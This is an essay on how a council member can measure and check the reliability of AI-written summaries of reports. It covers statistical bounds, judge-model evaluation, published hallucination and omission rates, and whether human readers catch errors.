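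$$\pi_u = 1 - \alpha^{1/n}$$

With *α* at 0.05 and *n* at 30, the bound is 9.5 per cent, so even if all 30 summaries are good, nearly one in ten of the system's summaries could still be bad. She would need 59 clean summaries for a bound of 5 per cent and 299 for a bound of 1 per cent. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends that surgeons approximate the bound by dividing 3 by the number of cases when there are more than 30.

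Even one or two bad summaries raise the upper bound considerably.

| Summaries checked | None bad | One bad | Two bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 14.9% | 19.5% |
| 59 | 5.0% | 7.8% | 10.3% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 2.1% |

She has to choose the sample size in advance. If she finds a bad summary and keeps adding more summaries to the sample until the bound looks acceptable, it is no longer a 95 per cent bound.

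How large a sample she needs depends on her stake. If the stake is 300 minutes, trusting a summary beats a 20-minute targeted check as long as the chance of a bad one is below about 16 per cent, and 18 clean summaries bring the bound under that. At a stake of 600 minutes she would need 44, and at 3,600 about 300. Using the bound is cautious. After 30 clean summaries, someone who began by considering every rate equally likely would put the chance that the next one is bad at 1 in 32, or about 3 per cent.

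Eighteen full checks would take the councillor 18 hours. She would recover that time after relying on about 16 summaries of reports she would otherwise have read. If the 12 members of her committee shared the work, checking 60 summaries would take each member five hours. A sample of 300 would take each of them 25 hours, which few committees would accept.

The bound also assumes that a full check catches every bad summary. If the councillor catches only half of them, a clean sample of 30 gives a bound of 19 per cent. She therefore needs some idea of what share of bad summaries she misses.

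### Estimating the errors that nobody found

Two people who check the same summaries separately can estimate how many errors both of them missed. The mathematician George Pólya explained the method in a one-page note, *Probabilities in Proofreading* (1976). Suppose there are *M* errors, and the first reader notices each with probability *p* and the second with probability *q*. If they work independently, the first should find about *Mp* errors, the second about *Mq*, and both about *Mpq*. With *A*, *B* and *C* for the numbers they actually find,

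$$M \approx \frac{AB}{C}, \qquad \text{unseen} \approx \frac{(A-C)(B-C)}{C}$$

Suppose the councillor and a colleague check the same 30 summaries, and this time they find errors. She finds 12, he finds 10, and six are on both lists. The estimated total is 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. Together they have found 16, so about four remain unseen. The overlap also gives their detection rates, because she found six of the 10 errors on his list (60 per cent) and he found six of the 12 on hers (50 per cent).

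Pólya called independence "an essential assumption", but it is doubtful here. Suppose the summaries also contain ten overgeneralisations that both readers accept because the wording sounds reasonable. The counts stay at 12, 10 and 6, so the estimate is still 20, but the true total is 30 and both readers have missed 14 errors. A large overlap can mean that both readers are thorough, or that both notice only the obvious errors.

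Tierney (1983), in *The Hazards of Optimal Proofreading*, showed how far off such estimates can be when some errors are harder to spot than others, as a wrong cross-reference is harder to spot than "adn". In one of his examples, a reader has an average chance of 90 per cent of noticing an error. After four readings, about 22 times as many errors remain as predicted by a formula that assumes all errors are equally easy to spot. Only about two errors in 1,000 survive, but readers with detection rates of 50 or 60 per cent would leave many more.

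*Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) tested estimates of this kind on software requirements documents whose defects were already known. No version was accurate enough with fewer than four readers. With four or five, versions that allow for some defects being harder to find than others were typically off by 5 to 16 per cent. The estimates were usually too low, so the councillor and her colleague should treat four unseen errors as a minimum.

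Adding readers can't solve the problem if they all have the same blind spot. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) compared nine selections of research papers made by people and language models. Seven of the 316 relevant papers appeared in only one selection, and in each case people had made that selection. The comparison can't show how many relevant papers all nine selections missed. Two runs of the same model would probably be an especially poor pair of readers, because they are likely to miss the same things.

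### Planted errors and familiar documents

Planting errors in a sample is a direct way to measure a reader's detection rate. Harlan Mills proposed the method for software in 1972, as Briand and colleagues recount. Suppose a colleague plants ten errors in the councillor's sample and keeps a list of them. If she finds eight, her detection rate is about 80 per cent. If she also finds 12 real errors, the estimated total of real errors is 12 / 0.8 = 15. Critics replied that planted errors are much easier to find than real ones. If so, her detection rate for real errors is below 80 per cent, and the sample contains more than 15 of them.

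The errors should therefore resemble the ones that models make. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) gives examples from scientific manuscripts. In one, a speed-up of 2.25 times becomes 2.5 times, and in another, "performs comparably to prior methods" becomes a claim that the method consistently surpasses them all. The colleague could also delete an important sentence from a summary to test whether the councillor notices omissions.

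Planted errors can also test a checker. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model* (2025), researchers put errors into a table of facts that people had extracted from publications, then had a language model review it. The model caught one of ten wrong publication dates. It also approved two irrelevant passages that weren't from the documents and cited page numbers for them. The test used extracted facts, not summaries, but a user who saw only the page numbers might have thought the model had checked the passages.

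A faster way to test a system is to give it documents the user already knows. The councillor can have it summarise reports she wrote or studied closely last year. Comparing a summary with a report she knows takes her about 10 minutes instead of 60, so 30 trials take five hours. She can also judge omissions well, because she knows what mattered in each report. The UC Davis doctors had the same advantage when they rated notes of their own visits, and the survey took them a median of 38 seconds.

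Familiar documents aren't a random sample, though. The councillor knows the reports on her own subjects best, and the system may do worse on others. If the reports are public, the model may have been trained on them or on news about them, which could help it get facts right that it would get wrong in a new report. She may also read a vague claim charitably because she knows what it ought to mean. Familiar documents are therefore better for exposing a bad system quickly than for showing that the error rate is low.

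### Correcting a judge model with human labels

A council that produces thousands of summaries a year could have a judge model score them all, but the resulting error rate would include the judge model's own mistakes. Prediction-powered inference, a statistical method from 2023, uses a small set of human labels to measure and remove this bias. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, write the estimate as

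$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\tilde s_i \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(s_j-\tilde s_j\big)$$

Here $\tilde s$ is 1 if the judge model rates a summary as sound and 0 if not, and *s* is the human rating on the same scale. The first average covers the *N* summaries that only the judge model has rated. The second covers the *n* summaries that people have also checked, and corrects the first by the average difference between the two ratings.

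Suppose the judge model labels 90 per cent of 2,000 summaries as sound. On another 100, it labels 91 as sound, but people label only 84 as sound. Subtracting this difference of 7 percentage points from 90 per cent gives an estimate that 83 per cent of summaries are sound. The estimate is unbiased even if the judge model is too lenient, provided that both groups were drawn at random from the same set of summaries and the human labels are right.

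The labels save work only if the judge model's verdicts vary with the human ones. With *ρ* for the correlation between the two, *n* human labels can do the work of at most

$$\frac{n}{1-\rho^2}$$

labels without a judge model. To reach this limit, the method has to give the judge model's scores the best possible weight and have a very large number of them. Suppose that, in the 100 double-checked summaries, the judge model passes nine bad ones and rejects two sound ones. Then $\rho^2$ is about 0.28, and the 100 labels are worth at most about 139. For the same precision, the council would need about 28 per cent fewer human checks.

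The same method can compare two summarising systems. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, applied it to machine translation and found a similar rule, that the share of human labels saved is roughly the squared correlation between the per-item differences in human and automatic scores. They also warn that the usual intervals rest on approximations that can fail in small samples. A councillor with 30 clean summaries should use the exact bound instead.

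### How few labels this can save

Dorner and colleagues proved that when the judge model is no more accurate than the model it judges, no such method can reduce the number of human labels by more than half. The result holds under these conditions:

- Each summary gets a human verdict of sound or not sound, and the judge model's verdict is also one or the other.
- The summaries are independent random draws from one population, with no deliberate oversampling of some kinds.
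- The estimate is unbiased and uses only the two sets of verdicts, not the content of the summaries.
- The judge model agrees with the human verdict at least half the time, but no more often than the judged system is right.

In symbols, with *AG* for the rate of agreement and *b* for the share of outputs that are truly sound, the last condition is

$$0.5 \le AG \le b$$

It follows that $\rho^2$ is at most 0.5, so *n* labels are worth at most 2*n*.

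The last condition can cover even judge models that often agree with people. If 95 per cent of a system's summaries are sound, a judge model that approved all of them would agree with people 95 per cent of the time. The limit here applies to any judge model that agrees with people from 50 to 95 per cent of the time. Agreement is also a poor guide to how many labels a judge model saves. One that rejected 5 per cent of these summaries at random would agree with people on 90.5 per cent of them but save no labels.

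Savings can be small even where the limit doesn't apply. In the council's example, the judge model agreed with people on 89 of 100 summaries, and only 84 were sound, yet using the judge was equivalent to having only 1.39 times as many human labels. Dorner and colleagues found the same tendency in tests with 2024 models on multiple-choice questions and chat replies, though they didn't test summaries. With yes-or-no verdicts, gains stayed below a factor of two except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B.

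They also extended the limit to judge models that give probabilities, but only for prediction-powered inference, not for every unbiased method. If the recalibrated judge model makes half as many mistakes as the model it judges, the limit rises from two to four. Sampling some kinds of document separately might also help, but in their tests it rarely saved more than half the labels.

The most promising exception is tasks that are much easier to judge than to do. A judge model could therefore save more human labels in counting unsupported claims, which are fairly easy to check, than in counting omissions.

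### Unusual documents and unannounced changes

A system can have a good average score and still make serious errors. Taylor and colleagues combined the severity scores into a quality score from 0 to 4, and the median note scored a perfect 4.0, although about one note in 19 had a serious error. The councillor's lighting report may also be unlike most of her sample. If one report in 100 has its main results in long tables, a random sample of 59 has a 55 per cent chance of including no such report. The system could get every report of that kind wrong and still have a low overall error rate.

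Defenders of the view reply that the councillor should sample each type of document separately. Drug safety specialists do this for groups of patients, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the shortcut of dividing 3 by the number of cases also works for subgroups by age or sex. But separate bounds take more checking. If she splits 60 clean summaries evenly among four types of report, the bound for each type is about 18 per cent. A 5 per cent bound for each would take 236 full checks in total. She could do fewer by sampling heavily only the types she often has to vote on.

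Errors also cluster within documents. *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation* reports 19 hallucinations at a Japanese hospital, of which nine were in the section on physical function. Across all sections, the most common kind was an outdated value or assessment presented as current. If errors tend to occur together, 600 correct claims from 30 summaries of 20 claims each are weaker evidence than 600 separate tests would be. The councillor should therefore count summaries, not claims. Clusters can also help her, because if most errors in a sample are old figures, she knows what to look up in the next summary.

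A supplier may also change the model without telling its users. Taylor and colleagues want continued monitoring because the software may drift and doctors may become less careful. *Regulating the drafting fiction*, a review of official guidance on similar software, calls verification a "moving target" for the same reasons. Taylor and colleagues suggest tracking how much of each draft doctors edit, which requires almost no extra resources. But individual doctors changed between 1.9 and 69.3 per cent of the words on average, so a fall in editing could mean better drafts or less careful doctors.

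The councillor could keep her sample of 30 reports, with notes on what each summary must contain, and have the model summarise them again whenever she learns or suspects that it has changed. She could also fully check five new summaries a month. If the rate of bad summaries rose to 20 per cent, she would have a 67 per cent chance of finding one within a month and an 89 per cent chance within two. If it rose only to 5 per cent, her chance in the first month would be 23 per cent. These checks can catch a large drop in quality, but a small one could go unnoticed for months.

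Where the stakes are high, supporters of this view can combine the measured rate with heavier checks. *Auditing the Judge* (2026), a paper on choosing which model outputs people should review, gives the error rate among the outputs that nobody reviews as

$$\varrho = \pi_0\,\frac{1-R}{1-b}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the overall error rate, *b* is now the share of outputs that people review and *R* is the share of all bad outputs that falls within it. Suppose 5 per cent of summaries are bad, and the councillor fully checks the 20 per cent that a checker ranks as riskiest. If these include 60 per cent of the bad ones, the rate among the rest is 0.05 × 0.4 / 0.8, or 2.5 per cent. Had she picked the 20 per cent at random, it would have stayed at about 5 per cent. At a stake of 600 minutes, she can trust the remaining summaries. At 3,600, a rate of 2.5 per cent is still too high, and she should make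 a targeted check of each one before she votes.

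## How often current summaries are wrong

The councillor's best choice depends on *q*, the chance that her summary would mislead her. She can trust it without checking if *q* is below about 16 per cent at a stake of 300 minutes, below 7 per cent at 600 and below 1 per cent at 3,600. Published error rates fall on both sides of all three thresholds. In August 2025 the best models on Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* had error rates of 0.6 to 0.8 per cent. Two months later the European Broadcasting Union (EBU, 2025) reported that 45 per cent of AI assistants' answers about the news had at least one significant issue.

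Both figures can be right. The first is the share of summaries that a program scored as unfaithful to the article they condensed. The second is the share of answers that journalists thought could materially mislead someone, given by assistants that had to find their own sources.

### Errors per claim and errors per summary

Some studies count wrong claims and others count summaries with anything wrong in them. If each claim has a probability *e* of being wrong and errors are independent, a summary with *k* claims contains at least one error with probability

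$$1-(1-e)^k$$

For 20 claims at 2 per cent each, this is 33 per cent. Other rates and lengths give these results.

| Error rate per claim | 5 claims | 20 claims | 40 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2% | 10% | 18% |
| 1% | 5% | 18% | 33% |
| 2% | 10% | 33% | 55% |
| 5% | 23% | 64% | 87% |

Asgari and colleagues had doctors check 450 consultation notes generated by GPT-4. The doctors found hallucinations in 1.47 per cent of the sentences, a figure that Kahl and colleagues cite. The notes averaged 29 sentences, so if errors were independent, about 35 per cent of the notes would contain at least one hallucination. The true share is probably lower because errors tend to cluster.

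### Unsupported claims in supplied articles

Vectara's test is close to the councillor's situation because the model has to condense a single document. Vectara instructs it to use only the information in the passage, infer nothing and keep the summary under 20 per cent of the original length. The hallucination rate is the share of summaries that HHEM, the company's checker, classifies as hallucinated.

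The original test used 1,000 articles, so the difference between 0.6 and 0.8 per cent was about two summaries. Vectara concluded that the test could no longer distinguish between the best models and replaced it in late 2025. The new set has over 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens, on subjects such as law, medicine, finance and sport. Vectara classes about half of them as highly complex. One is an extract from a technical manual on how the electrical states of a chip's pins determine how a device starts.

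Rates on the new set were much higher. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, had the lowest at 3.3 per cent. Google's newly released and far more capable Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 13.6 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Grok-4 all exceeded 10 per cent. With this many articles, chance should shift each rate by less than one percentage point. Rates were consistently higher for complex articles than for simple ones.

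These are rates per summary. If a typical summary had 20 claims, errors in 13.6 per cent of summaries would mean that about 0.7 per cent of claims were wrong. The conversion is rough, since HHEM may pass a summary with one small mistake.

The score also doesn't count omissions. A model that only copied three sentences from the article would score very well. Combining material from several pages would give it more chances to make mistakes. This could be one reason a small model leads the ranking, though Vectara's launch results don't test that explanation.

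The choice of checker and texts can matter more than the choice of model. OpenAI's o3-mini-high had a hallucination rate of 0.8 per cent on Vectara's old test. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) lists a rate about 15 times as high, 12.5 per cent, in the ranking that Tamber and colleagues produced with FaithJudge, their judge model that sees human annotations. The two rankings use different texts as well as different checkers, so these numbers don't show how much each contributes to the difference. Researchers also dispute the labels behind such scores.

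Vectara sells HHEM and a tool for correcting hallucinations, so it gains if customers worry about hallucinations. It publishes its prompt and scoring rule and updates its rankings as new models appear. The councillor should look up the exact model and version that writes her summaries, because models from the same company can score differently. At the launch, Google's models had both the best score and one of the worse ones.

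### Whether reasoning models do worse

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which helps with mathematics and programming. Many of the models that exceeded 10 per cent on Vectara's new test are reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, while the same company's DeepSeek-V3.2 ranked near the top.

A plausible explanation is that a model working through a document draws conclusions and puts some of them in the summary. Vectara's prompt forbids inference, so HHEM may count a sensible conclusion as unsupported. The councillor might welcome some of those conclusions, but she couldn't find them in the report when she checked.

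In the FaithJudge ranking, by contrast, the three models with the lowest rates of the 12 on the poster can all reason before answering: Gemini 2.5 Flash (6.3 per cent), Gemini 2.5 Pro (6.7) and a later version of DeepSeek-R1 (9.8). GPT-4o, which doesn't, had a rate of 15.9 per cent. The poster shows only selected models, and the reasoning models on it are mostly newer than the others, so their lead may have little to do with reasoning.

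The University of Hong Kong's *Beware AI's Tall Tales*, a test of 37 models in Chinese, also ranked a reasoning model first, GPT-5 in its "Thinking" mode. That ranking combines faithfulness to a supplied text with general factual accuracy, so a model could do well mainly by knowing more facts.

The old Vectara test doesn't support a general rule either, since o3-mini-high is a reasoning model and was among the best on that test. The evidence is too mixed to justify the councillor avoiding reasoning models as a class. She would learn more by running one report through the same model with reasoning on and off and comparing the claims that differ.

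### Conclusions that become too broad

Peters and Chin-Yee measured how often summaries overgeneralise, which is hard to tell from HHEM's scores. They examined 4,900 summaries by ten models. Most were summaries of abstracts, the short accounts at the start of research papers, and 600 were of full medical articles. They selected the four older models in January 2024 and tested the six newer ones in March 2025. They marked a text as "generalised" if any of its conclusions dropped the limits on who or what it covered, moved from past to present tense, or recommended an action.

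They report that DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26 to 73 per cent of cases. These figures are the percentage of summaries with a generalised conclusion minus the percentage of original abstracts that already had one. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 had a generalised conclusion. With one prompt, 93 of Llama's 100 summaries did, a difference of 73. Claude 2's figure was −1 per cent because its summaries generalised very slightly less often than the abstracts.

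Peters and Chin-Yee also tried telling the models to avoid inaccuracies. The table shows how many summaries of the 100 medical abstracts contained a generalised conclusion, with and without that instruction.

| Model | Plain request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
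| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

Asking for accuracy made five of the six models worse, DeepSeek by far the most. The sixth, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, improved slightly, but that could be due to chance. Across all the abstracts, the request nearly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion. (Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so doubling the odds less than doubles the chance.) A third prompt, which told the models to take a deep breath and work step by step, made no clear difference overall.

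Nobody has shown why asking for accuracy backfires, but the request doesn't name a particular error to avoid, and a model can state a conclusion too broadly without getting any fact in it wrong. In Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, the two researchers suggest more specific instructions, such as requiring the model to report results in the past tense. That would turn "dimmer LED lamps reduce electricity use" into "electricity use fell", which is closer to the Eastmere report. But they didn't test such a prompt, and a past-tense sentence could still leave out the 12 streets and the summer.

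Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how much randomness is used in choosing each word, had a larger effect. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 76 per cent lower at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7. People who use a chatbot through its website generally can't change this setting, but a council that buys access for its own software can.

Peters and Chin-Yee say that newer models tended to do worse, but with the plain request this is true mainly of ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4.5 and both newer Claude models produced fewer generalised summaries of the medical abstracts than GPT-4 Turbo or Llama 2 did. Results differed more consistently by maker than by model age. None of the three Claude models differed clearly from the original abstracts, while all five GPT and Llama models newer than GPT-3.5 had more than twice the abstracts' odds of generalising.

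The study counts even harmless changes of tense, so it probably overstates how often such summaries would mislead a careful reader. It is more useful for choosing models and settings than for estimating *q*.

### Omissions in summaries of patient records

The best evidence on omissions comes from hospitals, because doctors can say what a patient's summary should have contained. Williams and colleagues had GPT-4 write discharge summaries from the doctors' notes for 100 randomly chosen emergency visits. The notes were typically about 800 words long, and the summaries about 235. Two emergency doctors in training compared each summary with its note and settled disagreements by discussion or by asking a senior colleague.

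Williams and colleagues found that 10 per cent of the summaries contradicted the note, 42 per cent added something to it and 47 per cent omitted relevant information. Only 33 per cent had no error. The summaries most often omitted findings from the physical examination, such as a cut or a heart murmur.

The figure for additions is probably too high for ordinary use. Fifteen of the 48 additions the reviewers described were guesses at redacted details, which wouldn't be missing from a hospital's own notes. The other 33 occurred even though the prompt told GPT-4 to include only information from the note, so such an instruction can't be relied on.

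The omission rate doesn't have this problem, but it depends on the reviewers' opinion of what was relevant. It may also understate how much is missing from a summary like the councillor's, which is a fortieth the length of the report. The summaries reviewed were nearly a third as long as their sources, so they had room for most of what mattered.

Kahl and colleagues studied a tool that hospitals were already starting to use. In August and September 2024, ten physicians in San Diego tried it on recent patient records and gave 208 summaries a simple rating, 133 of them positive. They also commented on 147 of the summaries. The comments included 71 favourable remarks, 46 about missing information, 20 about confusing content, 17 about irrelevant content and five about hallucinations. The physicians criticised some of the summaries they had rated positively, so a positive rating is weak evidence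 that a summary is complete.

Nobody compared every summary with the full record, so the 46 remarks on 147 summaries don't give an omission rate of 31 per cent. Kahl and colleagues point out that missing information is harder to detect than a hallucination, so the true number of omissions may have been higher.

In a full check of the consultation notes that Asgari and colleagues examined, doctors found about 1,700 omissions and 190 hallucinations. That ratio of nine to one is almost the same as 46 to five. The omission rate that Kahl and colleagues quote, 3.45 per cent, is only a little more than twice the hallucination rate of 1.47 per cent because the first is a share of 49,590 transcript sentences and the second a share of 12,999 note sentences. An average note left out nearly four sentences' worth of material that a doctor thought it should have contained.

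Far fewer summaries contained an error that could do serious harm. In the study by Williams and colleagues, a senior doctor rated every error in the GPT-4 summaries on a scale from 0 (no potential for harm) to 7 (potential for death). The average score was 0.57. Three errors scored 4 or more, which means they could cause permanent harm. One was the invented stroke that replaced a redacted diagnosis. The other two were omissions. One summary didn't mention that the hospital had activated its emergency procedure for strokes, and another left out an eye pressure measurement.

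Three serious errors in 100 summaries is close to the result from UC Davis, where doctors found a high-severity error in 5.3 per cent of drafted consultation notes, with an interval of about 3 to 8 per cent. If the councillor's summaries are similar, she can trust them at a stake of 300 minutes, since both figures are well under the 16 per cent threshold. At 600 minutes the threshold is 7 per cent, which is within the UC Davis interval, and at 3,600 both figures are too high for her to skip a check. The comparison is loose because a doctor who misses a cut on an arm can look at the patient again, while the councillor votes only once.

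### Answers about the news

The 45 per cent figure that news organisations often cite as evidence that AI summaries are unreliable measures more than summarising, because the assistants had to find suitable articles before they could report what the articles said. EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) describes how journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged more than 3,000 answers by ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity to questions about current affairs. According to EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), every broadcaster assessed the same 30 core questions, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?", and some added their own. They did the work in June and July 2025.

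Sourcing was the largest problem. Attributions were missing, misleading or wrong in 31 per cent of answers, and 20 per cent had major problems with accuracy. Gemini raised the overall figure a good deal, with a significant issue in 76 per cent of its answers, mainly because of poor sourcing. If the four assistants gave equal numbers of answers, the other three must have averaged about 35 per cent. When minor faults are included, 81 per cent of answers had some form of problem, according to The News International's *AI assistants distort news in nearly half their responses, EBU–BBC study finds*.

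Some of the errors couldn't occur in a summary of a supplied document. Copilot said that NATO had 30 members and that Sweden hadn't joined, and correctly cited a 2023 Canadian article that was out of date by 2025. If Copilot had been summarizing that article, the same statement would have been faithful.

The study also found errors of a kind familiar from summaries, in which an assistant misreported information that was available to it. ChatGPT said there had been only seven cases of bird flu "in the UK and Europe", but the number was for the UK alone. Gemini wrote that Donald Trump's tariffs on Canada and Mexico applied to goods "including fentanyl-related items", but the White House page it cited presented the tariffs as a punishment for failing to stop the fentanyl trade.

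The 20 per cent figure for accuracy is therefore more relevant to the councillor than the 45 per cent figure, but it still counts errors caused by poor choice of sources along with those caused by misreading. So she should probably expect more errors when she asks an assistant what is known about street lighting than when she gives it the lighting report to summarise.

### Compared with human writers

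An AI's error rate is more informative when compared with that of the person who would otherwise do the work. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, seven British family doctors wrote 70 imaginary patient records. Between November 2023 and January 2024, GPT-4 and a doctor who hadn't written the record each summarized it in about 100 words. Three doctors who had not previously seen the record or either summary then rated both summaries without being told who had written them.

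The raters found 11 inaccuracies in the GPT-4 summaries and 12 in the doctors'. Only one of the 11 was labelled a hallucination. That summary gave worsening diabetes as the reason for a higher dose of medication, but the record showed that the doctor had raised the dose because the patient tolerated the drug well. At most about one in six summaries in either group contained an inaccuracy.

*Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* also reports that GPT-4 was less likely than the doctors to omit important information. The hospital studies had no human summaries for comparison, so they don't contradict this finding. A doctor might also have left something relevant out of nearly half of the emergency summaries.

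GPT-4's summaries were more complete but included more unnecessary material. Raters agreed that a summary contained nothing superfluous in 92 per cent of ratings for the doctors and 41 per cent for GPT-4. Overall they gave the doctors 7.39 out of 10 and GPT-4 7.00. They also guessed the author correctly about 90 per cent of the time, so the ratings weren't really blind, and any prejudice for or against AI could have affected them. The records were shorter and tidier than real ones, and the doctors knew that colleagues would mark their work.

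Models were much more likely than human experts to state conclusions too broadly. Peters and Chin-Yee compared models' summaries of 100 medical articles with expert-written summaries from *NEJM Journal Watch*, which covers new research for doctors. The experts' summaries were not clearly more general than the articles. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts' (95 per cent interval 3.06 to 7.70).

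Utrecht University describes this as "nearly five times as likely", which overstates the difference. If 30 per cent of the experts' summaries contained a generalised conclusion, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean that about 68 per cent of the models' summaries did, a little over twice as many. The 4.85 is also an average, and the ratios for individual models ranged from about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo to 29 for DeepSeek. The comparison included no Claude models, which had done best on abstracts.

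The writers in the two human comparisons had different experience. The family doctors don't normally write summaries, according to the study that included them, while the *Journal Watch* writers do it for publication. A model may match a busy professional who summarises occasionally and still fall short of a specialist. The councillor's alternative is her own notes, which she assumed would be sound 95 per cent of the time, but nobody has checked those either.

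### Longer documents

Most of these tests used documents shorter than the councillor's 12,000-word lighting report. The emergency notes were about 800 words long, and Williams and colleagues excluded any of 3,500 tokens or more. Vectara's new articles include longer ones, up to 32,000 tokens (roughly 24,000 words). When Vectara divided the articles into ten groups by length, hallucination rates generally rose with length. A model's hallucination rate on her report is therefore likely to be higher than its average on that test, particularly if the report has technical sections.

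Overgeneralisation may also increase with the length of the source text. Compared with the original abstracts, ChatGPT-4o's summaries had about 9 times the odds of a generalised conclusion, and DeepSeek's had about 3 times. Compared with full articles, the odds were about 24 times as high for ChatGPT-4o and 41 times for DeepSeek. A full article contains many more qualifications that a summary can leave out. But the two comparisons used different sets of papers and different mixes of prompts, so length may not explain the entire difference.

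There is less evidence on summaries of whole books, and it is older. FABLES, a 2024 study of book summaries, found Claude models more faithful than GPT models. Peters and Chin-Yee cite this as a reason for including Claude in their own tests, where it again did better. Because one study used books and the other used scientific abstracts, their agreement makes it less likely that either ranking was a fluke. However, Anthropic and OpenAI have since replaced the models tested, and a ranking doesn't show how many errors to expect in the summary of a particular book.

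### Older and newer models

Newer models have reduced some kinds of error more than others. Williams and colleagues gave the same 100 emergency notes to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The share of summaries with a contradiction fell from 36 per cent with GPT-3.5 to 10 per cent with GPT-4, and the share with an addition fell from 64 to 42 per cent. The share with an omission barely changed, from 50 to 47 per cent. GPT-4's summaries were also much shorter, with a median of 235 words against 370, so it kept about as much of what mattered in less space.

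Hallucination rates have been measured on the widest range of models. The early scores below 1 per cent came from an easier test, so the higher rates in late 2025 don't mean that models had got worse. But even then, a leading model could add unsupported material to more than one summary in ten when the articles were long and technical. For news answers, the EBU found some improvement on a BBC study from earlier in 2025, though error levels remained high.

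The overgeneralisation figures cover only models up to early 2025. They were stable when Peters and Chin-Yee gave some of the models the same texts again, so they aren't the result of one unusual run. But the Claude and ChatGPT results differed too much between versions to assume that the figures hold for a model released a year later.

The hospital studies of omissions are the most out of date, since they all used versions of GPT-4 from 2023 or its close successors. Newer models should remove one cause of omissions, the limit on how much text a model can read at once. GPT-5.1 accepts 400,000 tokens, while the tool that Kahl and colleagues studied accepted 8,192. But physicians often complained that the tool left out information from a note it had read and summarised. A higher limit wouldn't by itself correct that, and Kahl and colleagues warn that giving a model more text can sometimes confuse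 it. The lighting report would fit easily into any current model, so the limit wouldn't explain a summary that left out the broken hip.

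## Whether readers notice the errors

An error in the lighting summary does less damage if the councillor notices it before she votes. The detection rates used for her so far, 0.9 for a full check and 0.6 for a targeted one, were invented. In experiments, people have caught from a third to about nine tenths of errors.

To catch a wrong claim, she has to compare it with the source, and she has to see that the two don't match. If *L* is the share of errors that she compares with the source and *S* is the share of those that she recognises, her detection rate is

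$$D = L \times S$$

If a reader checks half of a summary's errors against the original report and recognises 80 per cent of those, she catches 40 per cent of the errors. Getting better at recognising errors could raise this to 50 per cent at most, while checking every claim would raise it to 80 per cent. It therefore matters whether readers miss errors because they don't check the claims or because they don't recognise the errors when they do.

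### Why errors get through

Readers who haven't seen the source can often judge a claim only by whether it sounds right. For *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*, Shoufan and Esmaeil (2026) asked 63 computer engineering students how they identify hallucinations. Of 96 usable comments, 46 per cent described some kind of verification, and about a third of those involved going back to the same model, for example by asking the question again. The other comments described impressions, such as an answer that seemed illogical, too general or off the subject. These figures are shares of comments, not students, and they cover all kinds of AI answers, not just summaries.

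Readers can spot absurd errors without checking the source. TecnoAndroid's *Riassunti IA, ChatGPT e Gemini riscrivono i ricordi di chi legge* describes an AI-generated police report in which an officer turned into a frog, an error caused by a cartoon playing in the background. But the false claim that Eastmere's engineer recommended more lamps sounds right, because an engineer might well do so after a trial that cut electricity use by 44 per cent.

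Good writing can add to readers' trust. In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) showed 69 people with machine-learning expertise three kinds of research abstract: the original, one generated by a model from the full paper, and one rewritten by a model from the original. The readers were confident they could tell them apart, but they couldn't do so reliably. They rated the rewritten abstracts as the most trustworthy. The rewriting model had seen only the title and the original abstract, so the extra trust came from the wording rather than new evidence. The fully generated abstracts, which came from a small model, got the lowest ratings. The study didn't test whether readers noticed errors.

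An omission gives the reader nothing to be suspicious of. The Eastmere summary reads perfectly well without the broken hip.

A long run of good summaries also makes readers less watchful, which psychologists call automation complacency. Readers can sensibly relax somewhat as a system improves, but if they relax too much, they may miss more bad summaries than before. Suppose the share of summaries that are bad falls from 10 to 4 per cent, and readers relax so much that they catch 40 per cent of the bad ones instead of 80. Unnoticed bad summaries then rise from 2 to 2.4 per cent of the total, even though the system has improved.

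### Physicians and drafted replies

The clearest demonstration of missed errors involves replies to patients, not summaries. Biro and colleagues (2025), in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, had 20 primary care physicians review and edit 18 AI-drafted replies in a simulation. Four of the drafts contained errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists:

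- a typing error in the name of a medicine
- out-of-date advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug

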